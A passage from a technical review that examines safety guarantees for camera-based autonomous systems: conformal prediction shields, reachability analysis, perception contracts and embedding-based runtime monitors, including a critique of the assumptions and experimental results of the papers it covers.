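| The prediction set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α | The new image and the calibration images are exchangeable | Proved |
| For one step: a permitted action has a risk of at most λ with probability at least 1 − α | Calibration data would have to match what the shielded aircraft encounters | Stated as an aim |
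| For a whole run with perfect perception: the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ᵀ | The initial state has a permitted action, and the aircraft can never get stuck | Proved |
| For a whole run with imperfect perception: any bound | | Left to future work |

The abstract presents one-step safety as a result of the construction, but the main text leaves the proof to future work. Even with suitable calibration data, coverage could be lower on the images where the aircraft acts, because it acts only when the set leaves it a permitted action. Suppose the sets miss the true state for 10 of 1,000 images, and 800 sets leave no permitted action. If all 10 misses are among the other 200, then 5% of the sets the aircraft acts on are wrong, despite 99% coverage overall. This concern is realistic because larger sets are more likely both to contain the true state and to leave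 no permitted action.

The one-step guarantee would also be optimistic, because the risk σ is calculated as if perception were perfect after the current step and the aircraft then made the safest choices.

The proved bound on the probability of failure during a run is weak for long runs. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Scarbro and colleagues give a simple system that reaches this bound exactly, so a tighter bound requires more information about the system. Computing the risk with a longer lookahead does not tighten the bound.

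Still, many earlier probabilistic shields have no such bound. They compare each action with the safest one available, so they permit a very dangerous action when every alternative is almost as dangerous. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, confirm that these shields do not guarantee safety over a whole run. Scarbro and colleagues avoid the problem by using the same limit λ in every state, but an aircraft can then get stuck even with perfect perception.

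### One per cent per step over a hundred steps

Suppose the prediction set has a 1% chance of missing the true state at each step. By the union bound, the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, whether or not the misses are independent. This limit is 10% for ten steps and 100% for a hundred, so it gives no guarantee for a run of a hundred steps.

The true share of runs with at least one miss depends on how the misses are correlated. It could be as low as 1%, if a dirty lens spoils every image in one run out of a hundred, or as high as 100%, if every run has exactly one miss. Not every miss causes an accident, but a proof based only on coverage has to treat each one as a possible accident.

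A stronger assumption is that the probability of a miss is at most 1% at every step, whatever has happened before. The probability of a 100-step run without misses is then at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* mentions a 2002 proof that errors are independent across time steps in online conformal prediction. The proof applies when the data are exchangeable and the system learns the correct answer after each prediction. Neither condition holds for an aircraft in service, where each image closely resembles the last.

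A designer with recordings of complete runs can do better. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) divides the permitted error probability among the steps. A total of 1% over a hundred steps leaves 0.01% for each step, which requires at least 9,999 recorded runs. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) instead gives each run a single score, its largest weighted error at any step. A 99% guarantee for the whole run then needs only 99 recordings to set the threshold, plus separate ones to choose the weights. However, because the threshold reflects the worst moment of each run, the sets may be large at every step.

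This second method requires only that whole runs be exchangeable. As *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) points out, errors within a run may be correlated, so a dirty lens is not a problem if it is as common in the recordings as in deployment.

The designer can also skip the prediction sets and test the complete system. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) runs the final controller from independent starting points and counts the failures. If 300 runs produce none, its formula gives 95% confidence that at least 99% of future runs will be safe. The result covers only that controller under the tested conditions, so any change to the shield requires new tests.

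### Taxiing safely or getting stuck

In simulation, Scarbro and colleagues used a small robot with a camera in place of the aircraft. They took 5,500 images from random places on the taxiway and used 60% to train the network, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing. The network had to recognise five positions across the taxiway and three headings, which gives 15 states. The aircraft always started on the centre line, pointing straight ahead.

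The researchers compared coverages of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, and risk limits of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The baseline was the same network without conformal prediction, with a shield that treated the network's best guess as the true state. For each combination, they calculated the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing a run of up to 30 steps. They did this for the worst permitted action, a random one and the safest one.

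The calculation used a model of the system instead of live images. For each true state, the model used how often each prediction set occurred in the test images to draw a new set at each step. The model therefore left out errors that persist from frame to frame, such as those caused by a dirty lens. The test data also had only about 55 images per state, too few to measure reliably how often the sets miss a particular state.

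Conformal prediction generally made failures less likely than in the baseline. With 95% coverage, the aircraft rarely got stuck and completed more runs than the baseline. With higher coverage, the prediction sets were larger, the aircraft got stuck much more often, and it completed fewer runs. A stricter risk limit had a similar effect. The baseline could not get stuck because its shield permitted at least one action in every state.

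Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, later tested the conformal shield with the same simulated perception data and a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They compared it with their own two shields, which take earlier observations into account. The table shows the results for runs of 20 steps, with their two shields at the settings that gave the fewest failures.

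| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| History, one estimate | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| History, range of estimates | 32% | 46% | 22% |

At 99.5% coverage, 171 of the 200 runs got stuck, 25 failed and 4 reached the end. The failure rate was therefore low mostly because runs stopped before they could fail. This may be acceptable if stopping is harmless, but the aircraft rarely completes its task. None of the four shields would be usable on a real taxiway.

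### How a shield can undermine its own calibration

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee if the aircraft encounters images unlike those in the calibration set. Fog, darkness or an unfamiliar taxiway could cause this, and so could the shield, because it changes where the aircraft goes.

Suppose the sets miss the true state for 0.5% of images near the centre line and 5% of images near the edge. If 10% of the calibration images come from the edge, the overall miss rate is 0.95%, so coverage is just above 99%. If the shielded aircraft then spends half its time near the edge, the miss rate rises to 2.75%, even though the network and the weather have not changed.

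Scarbro and colleagues suggest recording new calibration data with the shielded aircraft, computing a new threshold and repeating. But every new threshold changes the aircraft's behaviour again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and gives the example of a pedestrian who reacts to a vehicle's new safety distance. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a threshold at which the data stop shifting. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a safety margin to the old threshold, based on how much changing the policy can affect the errors. This requires a known limit on that effect.

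Another approach is to give more weight to calibration images that will be more common in operation. In the example, each edge image would count five times as much as before. According to *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026), this restores the coverage guarantee if the ratio between the old and new frequencies is known. That ratio is hard to estimate for complex data such as images. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) avoids the estimate by starting from a policy already known to be safe and limiting how far a new policy may depart from it. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* argues that this controls the risk only on average, so a particular deployment can still be unsafe. Its own method is designed to make each deployment safe with high probability, but the guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds exactly only as the amount of data approaches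 infinity.

Scarbro and Mangal measure the error rates separately for each true state. In the example, they would use 0.5% for the centre and 5% for the edge, and these rates remain correct however often the aircraft visits the edge. Fog is harder to handle because it changes the rates. Their method uses a confidence interval for each rate, so it tolerates small changes, but heavy fog could push the true rates outside the intervals.

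### Rules that depend on the past

The taxiing rule concerns only the aircraft's present state, but the driving rule also depends on whether there was a reason for caution one step earlier. With perfect perception, a shield can track this by following the rule's automaton, as the water-tank shield does for the three-second rule. If perception gives prediction sets instead, the shield would have to track every state the automaton might be in. For example, if the set for one image includes both "blocked" and "clear", the automaton may be in "caution pending", so the car must be slow in the next step.

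If a rule depends only on the current step, a missed obstacle leads to a wrong decision for only that step. Under a rule such as "after a fault, never restart the machine", a single missed fault makes every later decision unreliable, even if perception is perfect from then on. Coverage at the current step is not enough for such a rule, because the sets must also have been correct at every earlier step that mattered.

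*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles rules that depend on past events by combining an automaton with a model of the environment whose probabilities are uncertain. It bounds the probability of breaking a rule at any time during a run, but it accounts only for uncertainty about how the environment behaves, not about what a camera shows.

Scarbro and Mangal's shield handles uncertain perception, and it has memory of a different kind. It keeps a range of probabilities for each possible state and updates the range after every action and observation. In one of their examples, a system is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise in state 2. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the worst case for state 1, its new probability is

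(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and in the best case it is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield permits it when the required probability β is 0.5, but blocks it when β is 0.6.

They prove a safety guarantee for a whole run with imperfect perception, which the 2025 work left open. If the true error rates lie within the intervals, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, where γ is the minimum probability that an action permitted in the true state keeps the system safe for one more step. The designer chooses the confidence level at which the intervals contain the true rates.

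The bound still shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. In the main taxiing test, γ was 1 and β was 0.95, so the bound for 20 steps was 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Between 66% and 73% of the simulated runs avoided failure, including those that got stuck. For 100 steps, the bound would be 0.6%. The proof also assumes that the system's dynamics are known and that the network's errors depend only on the current state. A persistently dirty lens would violate the second assumption. The calculation took 83 milliseconds per decision for 16 states and was infeasible for 344 states.

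In principle, a designer could extend this shield to rules with memory by adding the automaton's state to the hidden states, but this would multiply the number of states, and the method already has difficulty with a few hundred. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) covers all of LTL under partial observability, but it computes a complete policy instead of a shield for an existing one. Because the general problem is undecidable, its algorithm searches for the policy with the highest success probability it can verify. *REBA* (2026), which also concerns planning with partial observations, notes that existing shields for this setting rely on known dynamics or precomputed winning regions.

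Heck and colleagues identify a limit of shielding that applies even with perfect perception. Suppose an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each offering a safe action and a fatal one, and the rule permits a fatal outcome with probability at most 0.5. An agent that would choose the fatal action only in the first room satisfies the rule, while one that would choose it in both rooms violates it. A shield in the first room cannot distinguish these agents because it never observes what the agent would have done in the second, so it must either block an agent that satisfies the rule or permit one that violates it.

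## Verifying a vision-controlled system before it runs

Unlike a shield, reachability analysis is done before the system runs. It computes every state the system could enter from a given set of starting states, and if none of them is unsafe, no run can be unsafe. This is difficult with a camera in the loop because nobody can list all the images the camera might deliver. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves the images out of the analysis. It measures how far a network's estimates are from the truth, then computes which states are reachable under any error up to the measured size.

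### Every position a braking car could reach

Suppose a car approaches a wall and should stop at a mark half a metre in front of it. Let x be the distance to the mark in metres, so that the car hits the wall at x = −0.5. A network estimates x from camera images with an error v, and at each step the car covers half of the estimated distance:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (xₖ + vₖ)/2 = xₖ/2 − vₖ/2.

With perfect perception, a car that starts at 8 m moves to 4 m, 2 m and 1 m, and never passes the mark. If the perception error can be up to 1 m in either direction, each step halves the interval of possible positions and then adds half a metre at each end. An interval that starts 0.4 m wide grows towards a width of 2 m, and after five steps it includes positions beyond the wall, so the analysis cannot show that the car is safe.

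But the network may be that inaccurate only when the car is far from the mark. Suppose its error is up to 1 m when the car is more than 4 m away, and at most 0.2 m when it is closer.

| Step | Error up to 1 m everywhere | Width | Error up to 0.2 m within 4 m | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 to 8.2 | 0.4 | 7.8 to 8.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 3.4 to 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 to 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.3 |
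| 3 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.65 to 1.5 | 0.85 |
| 4 | −0.45 to 1.45 | 1.9 | 0.23 to 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 5 | −0.73 to 1.23 | 1.95 | 0.01 to 0.53 | 0.51 |

With the second pair of bounds, the interval at step 1 crosses the boundary at 4 m, so the analysis splits it. The part from 3.4 to 4 leads to positions between 1.6 and 2.1, and the part from 4 to 4.6 leads to positions between 1.5 and 2.8. The first result lies inside the second, so the analysis can drop the first. From then on only the smaller error applies and the interval shrinks. Its lower end approaches −0.2, so the car never reaches the wall.

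### Error bounds from recorded runs

The systems that Geng and colleagues verify have the same structure but more dimensions. The equations of motion and the controller are known, and v includes all the uncertainty about the sensor and the network.

The method starts from recordings of complete runs of the finished system, which include both the true states and the network's estimates. The runs must be drawn independently from the same distribution as future runs, but errors within a run can depend on each other. Because the recordings come from the controller being verified, the method avoids the problem of a shield that changes the distribution of the images it relies on. Changing the controller would require new recordings.

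Some of the runs serve only to divide the state space into boxes, or regions. A genetic algorithm starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts, keeps the better half, and refills the population by combining and randomly altering the survivors. After 100 rounds it returns the cuts with the lowest value of

L = Σ γᵗ wᵢ ηᵢ.

The sum runs over all recorded samples. For a sample at time step t in region i, ηᵢ is the region's error bound and wᵢ is the number of samples in the region. Later samples count less because early uncertainty has more time to grow. With γ = 0.9, a sample at step 20 counts about an eighth as much as one at the start. The formula is a rule of thumb, and a low value doesn't guarantee small reachable sets.

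The remaining runs set the final bounds. A run's score in a region is its largest error there. From these scores, conformal prediction computes a bound for each region i that a new run's score exceeds with probability at most αᵢ. The αᵢ add up to 5%, so by the union bound a new run exceeds at least one of the bounds with probability at most 5%. Splitting the 5% equally among seven regions gives each 0.71%, which requires at least 139 recorded runs per region. Splitting it among 90 time steps instead would require 1,799 runs, more than the 1,500 available in the first case study. The algorithm can also give more of the 5% to regions with large errors.

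The recorded runs never enter some of the boxes. Geng and colleagues merge each empty box with the neighbour that has the smallest error bound. This is compatible with the overall 95% figure if runs almost never enter the empty boxes, but the bound in such a box is not based on any images from it.

### Splitting and merging reachable sets

Geng and colleagues compute the reachable sets with their own tool, Verisig, which represents each set as a polynomial plus an interval that covers the approximation error. At each step, the tool adds the region's error interval to the estimate, applies the controller, and then applies the equations of motion.

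A set splits into branches when it crosses a region boundary, as in the wall example, or when the controller could choose between different actions. One of the controllers always steers fully left or fully right. If the estimated deviation could be positive or negative, the analysis has to follow both choices, and the number of branches can grow exponentially.

When the number of branches exceeds a chosen limit, the algorithm groups those with nearby midpoints and encloses each group in one larger set. This set contains every reachable state in the group, so the result remains valid, but it also adds states that make the result more pessimistic. With at most 25 branches, the analysis of a small racing car took 49 hours and guaranteed a distance of only 9 cm from the wall. With 100 branches, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 21 cm. Raising the limit to 500 took 336 hours without increasing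 the guaranteed distance, because the car comes closest to the wall just after a corner, before most of the branches arise.

### What the 95% refers to

The final theorem states that a run stays inside the reachable sets at every step with probability at least 95%. If every perception error stays within the bound for its region, the sets contain the whole run with certainty. A run can therefore leave the sets only after an error exceeds its bound, which happens in at most 5% of runs. If the sets also contain no unsafe state, at least 95% of runs are safe. In the wall example, the car would then hit the wall in at most one run in twenty.

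The probability covers the starting state and the perception errors, but not mistakes in the equations of motion. The racing car's equations, for example, assume that its tyres never slip. The theorem also assumes a bound that holds in 95% of future runs, whereas conformal prediction reaches 95% on average over all the calibration sets that the researchers might have recorded. For any one set, the true figure can be somewhat lower.

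One unsafe run in twenty would be far too many for a real vehicle. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 with seven equal regions would require at least 69,999 recorded runs for each region.

### A mountain car and a racing car

The baseline in both case studies is the method from *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, which gives each time step its own error bound. The time step predicts the error poorly if runs pass through the same difficult place at different times.

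In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth until it can climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images. Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The second system is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 laser distance measurements. It has 4,000 five-second runs of 50 steps. The table gives the total size of the reachable sets over all steps. Coverage is the share of test runs in which every error stayed within its bound.

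| System | Error bounds | Total size of sets | Coverage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 h |
| Mountain Car | 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 h |
| Mountain Car | By time step (best baseline) | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 h |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 h |
| Racing car | By time step (best baseline) | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 h |

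In Mountain Car, using seven regions reduced the total by 21% but took five times as long to compute. With two or three regions, the method did worse than the best baseline. On the racing car, the sets were only 0.5% smaller, and the guaranteed distance from the wall increased from 19.8 to 21.0 cm. The region bounds held in more than the required 95% of test runs, so combining the regions less cautiously might tighten the bounds.

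Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images as a distribution shift. The images do differ from the network's training images, but the calibration runs contain the same blur. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens if conditions change after calibration, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### How much error the controller can tolerate

Sayan Mitra and colleagues first ask how accurate perception must be for the controller to remain safe, then test whether the network is that accurate. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) expresses the required accuracy as a perception contract, a set of permitted pairs of true state and estimate. The method starts with an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves if perception is perfect. A pair may belong to the contract only if the action based on the estimate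 still keeps the system in that set.

In the wall example, the position after a step is (x − v)/2, which must be at least −0.5, so the contract is v ≤ x + 1. At 8 m from the mark, the network can overestimate the distance by up to 9 m without causing a collision in the next step. The limit falls to 1 m at the mark and 0.6 m when the position is 0.4 m past it. Underestimates are always harmless here. Astorga and colleagues note that a car in the middle of its lane similarly tolerates larger errors than one at the edge.

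For systems with more variables, an algorithm learns the contract as a decision tree from a finite set of images with known true states. A verification program checks each proposed tree and returns a counterexample if some permitted estimate could break the invariant. Astorga and colleagues applied this method to a lane-keeping vehicle and to a farm robot that follows crop rows.

A contract for the perception network splits the safety argument into two claims. The first is that the system is safe if the network meets the contract, which a verification program can prove. The second is that the network does meet the contract, which needs extensive testing because no formal specification links images to true states. Testing against the contract is still stricter than waiting for accidents. For example, a car may stay in its lane on a dry road despite an error that would have taken it off a wet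 one, and testing against a contract that covers wet roads would reveal that error.

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) model how images arise from states and bound the geometric changes in the view. Their guarantee depends on real images varying only in the ways the model describes.

### Landing in the sun

A contract that holds in good light may fail at dusk. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that searches for the conditions under which a contract holds. It samples images over a range of conditions, fits a contract to the network's errors and computes the reachable states. If only some of these states are safe, it divides the starting states into smaller sets, removes some of the conditions and tries again. If none are safe, it returns them as a counterexample.

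They used this on a simulated aircraft that finds the runway with a camera from 2.3 km away. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had approved a range of ambient light levels and sun angles. All 30 simulated landings within that range were safe, compared with two of the ten outside it. One excluded area had nearly normal ambient light, but glare from the sun made the runway too bright for the network to find its key points. In some darker conditions, the network worked well because sunlight made up for the weak ambient light.

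The proof assumes that every estimate during a landing meets the contract, but the target was for only 90% of sampled estimates to do so. In the 30 safe landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates met the contract. The other 410 or so, an average of 14 per landing, violated it, so the proof's premise was usually false, even though every landing succeeded and only one left the computed sets. Geng and colleagues avoid this mismatch by scoring each run by its largest error. Li and colleagues also use the same samples to fit the contract and to estimate how often it holds, although their statistical formula applies to a contract fixed in advance.

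They acknowledge that the result depends on operational images following the distribution they sampled from. The approved range helps because an operator can measure the light before landing, but the range includes only the conditions the researchers chose to vary.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Applying a contract requires the true state, which a moving car doesn't have. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) therefore reverse the contract in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. They look for all the true states that could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts as if the riskiest were real. Suppose the network in the wall example reports 3.5 m. Because the error is smaller near the mark and larger farther away, the true distance could be between 3.3 and 3.7 m or between 4 and 4.5 m, so the corrected controller uses 3.3 m.

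Unlike the taxiing shield, which could leave the aircraft without a permitted action, the corrected controller always has a state to act on. The correction works only if an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one. This assumption is natural for the distance to the car ahead, since braking for the shortest possible distance is also safe at a longer one. It is more doubtful for position in a lane, because if the car could be at either edge, steering away from the left edge would take it out of the lane if it were actually at the right edge.

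Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system is safe if the risks have this ordering, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and the set of possible states always contains the true one. They learn the set from 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, recorded in simulated drives under 20 weather settings. A Bayesian neural network produces the set. Its weights are random, so repeated queries give a spread of possible states.

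The tests covered 54 scenarios, which combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe, which supports the second condition. With ordinary neural perception, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and these took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the set at some point. On separate test data the set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases, so the third condition fails fairly often. The controller evidently matters too, since with the same perception networks the correction rescued all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller and only six of 15 with another. Miao and colleagues also rely on experts to list the environmental factors that affect perception, and their tests do not show whether that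 list is complete.

### Checking a new environment

Geng and colleagues tested their bounds on runs from the same source as the calibration data. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a check for new environments. They divide the state space into tiles and estimate, for each tile, an interval for the probability of each size of perception error. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success consistent with these intervals. Before deploying the system in a new environment, they collect data there and calculate how likely it is that the new error probabilities lie within the original intervals.

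In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. This confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four datasets from the original environment, and 0 for each of ten environments with a constant bias in the estimates. The biased environments were easy cases, though, because the agent failed in at least 49% of runs in each. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not clearly label the resulting environments as changed or unchanged.

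The reported confidence is also weaker than the theorem requires, because it is the median over all tiles, while the theorem requires the intervals to hold in every tile at once. The errors could have changed completely in nearly half of the tiles, including those next to the barrier. If each of the 576 tiles had an independent confidence of 0.78, the probability that the intervals hold in all of them would be practically zero.

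The guarantee also depends heavily on the size of the tiles. When Peper and colleagues halved the side of each tile from 1 to 0.5, the guaranteed probability of success rose from 3.6% to 99.98%. The agent had not changed, so the low figure came from the coarse model.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

These methods at least state what they assume about perception, which is unusual. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees in 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software) and gave each assumption one or more labels. Only 8.5% of the labels concerned sensing and perception, compared with 53.8% for the mathematical model, such as how it simplifies the system or how well it matches reality. Another 19.0% concerned outside influences and fixed tools such as simulators, and 18.7% concerned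 physical matters such as timing and starting states.

Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27%, but assumptions about perception supported safety claims less often than they supported performance claims. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare. The survey probably undercounts both kinds of assumption, because the researchers labelled them by hand and could have put an assumption about a camera in a broad category such as "system abstraction". Their search also favoured papers on modelling and verification over papers on perception.

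The survey found that many safety guarantees hold only for certain starting states. The same is true for the mountain car, which Geng and colleagues start only between −0.55 and −0.45 because the controller can be unstable outside that range. The survey's most relevant recommendation for temporal rules is that authors should state the minimum detection rate their guarantee needs for each safety-critical kind of object. None of the error bounds above provides such a rate.

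### A missed pedestrian is not a position error

Researchers can use reachable sets to prove some temporal rules. For example, if every set from some step within two seconds onward lies below 30 km/h, then the rule "slow to below 30 km/h within two seconds" holds for all runs inside the sets. Each symbol in such a rule, such as "speed is below 30 km/h", is a threshold on a quantity whose error the researchers have bounded.

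Peper and colleagues illustrate their logic with a different kind of rule: whenever there is a pedestrian in the road, the car must stop within five seconds,

G(pedestrian → F[0,5] speed = 0).

Their experiments check only whether an agent reaches a position in time. A car could estimate its own position to the millimetre and still break the pedestrian rule, because a bound on position error doesn't limit how often the network fails to detect a pedestrian.

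One could treat "pedestrian" as another quantity, with the value 1 if someone is in the road and 0 otherwise. The error in a frame is then either 0 or 1, and so is the bound. If the bound is 1, the analysis must allow for a network that never reports the pedestrian, and the car may not brake. If the bound is 0, the network makes no mistakes in at least 95% of runs, but it could still miss every pedestrian if they are rare. Giving "pedestrian present" its own region would reveal the misses if enough recorded runs contain pedestrians and someone has labelled them. The analysis would also need a model of when and where people step into the road.

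The correction by Miao and colleagues has a similar gap. It adjusts the estimated distance to the car ahead, but in one of their bad-weather images the detector misses that car, so there is no distance to adjust. Even the true value of "tired" in the driving rule is hard to define. Tiredness has no agreed scale on which to bound the error, whereas position follows from equations of motion and can be measured with a better instrument.

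## Monitoring rules written over learned representations

The monitors, shields and proofs described so far all need symbols such as "blocked" or quantities such as the distance to a wall. A robot that acts directly on camera images may never compute either. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore write temporal rules about a neural network's internal representation of each image.

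This representation is an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained network (the encoder) computes from an image. In one experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, each camera frame becomes 3,840 numbers. Training tends to place images of similar scenes close together, but no single number represents the height of a gripper or whether it is holding a cup. A monitor therefore cannot check a condition such as "speed below 30 km/h" directly on the embedding. An engineer could train a classifier for each symbol, but Kapoor and colleagues object that every new concept would then need another classifier, which would make its own errors.

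### A predicate made from reference images

In embedding temporal logic (ETL), the engineer supplies reference images of the situation a rule is about, for example a gripper with nothing in it. A basic predicate has five parts: the set Z of embeddings of the reference images, a distance function d, a threshold ε, a comparison sign such as ≤, and an aggregation operator such as the minimum. For a new image with embedding z, the monitor computes

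δ(z) = min { d(z, g) : g in Z },

and the predicate is true if δ(z) ≤ ε. With these choices, an image counts as "gripper empty" if it lies within ε of at least one reference image.

Formulas combine such predicates with "not", "and" and "until", and F and G are defined from these as in LTLf. ETL has no "next" operator, so it cannot express the driving rule. ETL has a robustness score like that of STL. The robustness of the predicate above is ε − δ(z), and G takes the minimum over time. After each new frame, the monitor computes the rule's robustness on all the frames so far and raises an alert if the score is negative.

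Kapoor and colleagues give an example with the rule G(gripper empty) and a threshold of 0.409:

| | Frame 12 | Frame 13 | Frame 14 | Frame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest reference image | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| Threshold minus distance | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.006 | −0.018 |
| Robustness of the rule so far | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.006 | −0.018 |
| Alert | no | no | no | yes |

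The gripper has grasped an object in frame 15, so the alert is correct. Alerts are harder to interpret for a rule such as F goal. This rule is false until the robot reaches the goal, so by the paper's definition the monitor raises an alert from the first frame. An operator would have to read the alert as "not yet" rather than as a violation.

### What the recall guarantee covers

The threshold determines what the predicate means, and Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to set it. Both require recordings with the predicate's true value known for every frame, so ETL removes the need to train a classifier but not the need to label data. The first picks the threshold with the highest F1 score on these recordings. F1 balances precision (the share of the monitor's reports that are correct) against recall (the share of true cases that the monitor reports).

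The second method uses conformal prediction. Each recording's score is the largest distance among the frames where the predicate is really true. With 40 recordings and an error level of 10%, the threshold is the 37th smallest score. If a new recording is exchangeable with these 40, then with probability at least 90% the monitor detects every frame in it where the predicate is true.

The theorem holds for any encoder, even one that maps all images to the same point. All distances and the threshold would then be 0, so the predicate would be true in every frame. Recall would be perfect, but the monitor could not tell any two situations apart. The theorem therefore provides no evidence that closeness in the embedding space means anything.

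The effect of high recall on a monitor's safety also depends on the rule. For "never come near the obstacle", high recall of "near the obstacle" limits missed violations. For G(gripper empty), which requires the gripper to stay empty, high recall of "gripper empty" limits false alarms, but a generous threshold could classify a gripper holding an object as empty and miss the violation. The guarantee weakens when a rule combines predicates. If each of two predicates has a 90% guarantee, the union bound gives only 80% for both together.

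### Tests on a simulated car and robot arms

The first test used 100 runs of a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The rules were to reach one corner, to avoid another, to do both, and to visit two corners in order. With the threshold that gave the best F1 score, the monitor detected 94% of the frames in which the car was near the forbidden corner, but 31% of its reports were false. It was correct in 96.5% of all frames, but these figures imply that the car was near the corner in only about 7% of them, so a monitor that never reported anything would have been correct in about 93%. For the rule about visiting order, the monitor was correct in every test run.

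The conformal threshold, which Kapoor and colleagues present as the safer option because it favours recall, did not always raise recall. For the corner the car had to reach, recall rose from 0.83 to 0.93, while precision fell from 0.87 to 0.79. For the forbidden corner, recall fell from 0.94 to 0.92. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up an object and places it behind a wall, recall fell from 0.999 to 0.883 for grasping and from 1.000 to 0.916 for placing. An error level of 10% lets the method ignore the hardest recordings, and the other threshold happened to be more lenient in the cases where recall fell. A designer who wants fewer misses has to choose a lower error level and collect more recordings.

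The next comparison covered three simulated robot-arm tasks. The baselines, PCA-kmeans and logpZO, also work on embeddings, but they measure how unusual an image is compared with images from successful runs. The table shows F1 scores.

| Task | ETL, best-F1 threshold | ETL, conformal threshold | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
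| Pick and place | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

ETL has a small lead, but it disappears with the conformal threshold, the only version with a guarantee. No method did well on sorting. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the unusual situations in this task change the embeddings more ambiguously.

Finally, Kapoor and colleagues tested ETL on real recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot-arm demonstrations. On five tasks with two to four phases each, ETL had an average F1 score of 0.813 at recognising the current phase and found the right order of phases in four tasks. Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model that answered questions about the frames, scored 0.390 and got the order right in two. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, although the paper calls it state of the art, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current vision-language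 models could do. ETL also had an advantage because its encoder came from a video model trained on DROID. Even so, it scored only 0.531 on the task with four phases, where Qwen2-VL-2B scored 0.585.

### An open gripper before and after

ETL relies on images with close embeddings being alike in the way that matters for the rule. If two situations need different verdicts but have the same embedding, no threshold can separate them.

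In a further test on DROID, the monitor often reported releases that had not happened. Kapoor and colleagues selected 25 recordings in which the robot grasps an object and then releases it, and used 15 of them for testing. For "holding", precision was 0.72 and recall 0.75. For "released", recall was 1.00 but precision only 0.16, and the monitor agreed with the truth in 16% of frames. These figures mean that it reported a release in almost every frame. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between an open gripper approaching an object and one that has just let go.

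The paper also reports that the monitor still found the correct order, grasp before release, in every recording. This is weak evidence because the researchers chose recordings that contained that order. A monitor that reports a release almost constantly will find this order whenever it detects a grasp early enough.

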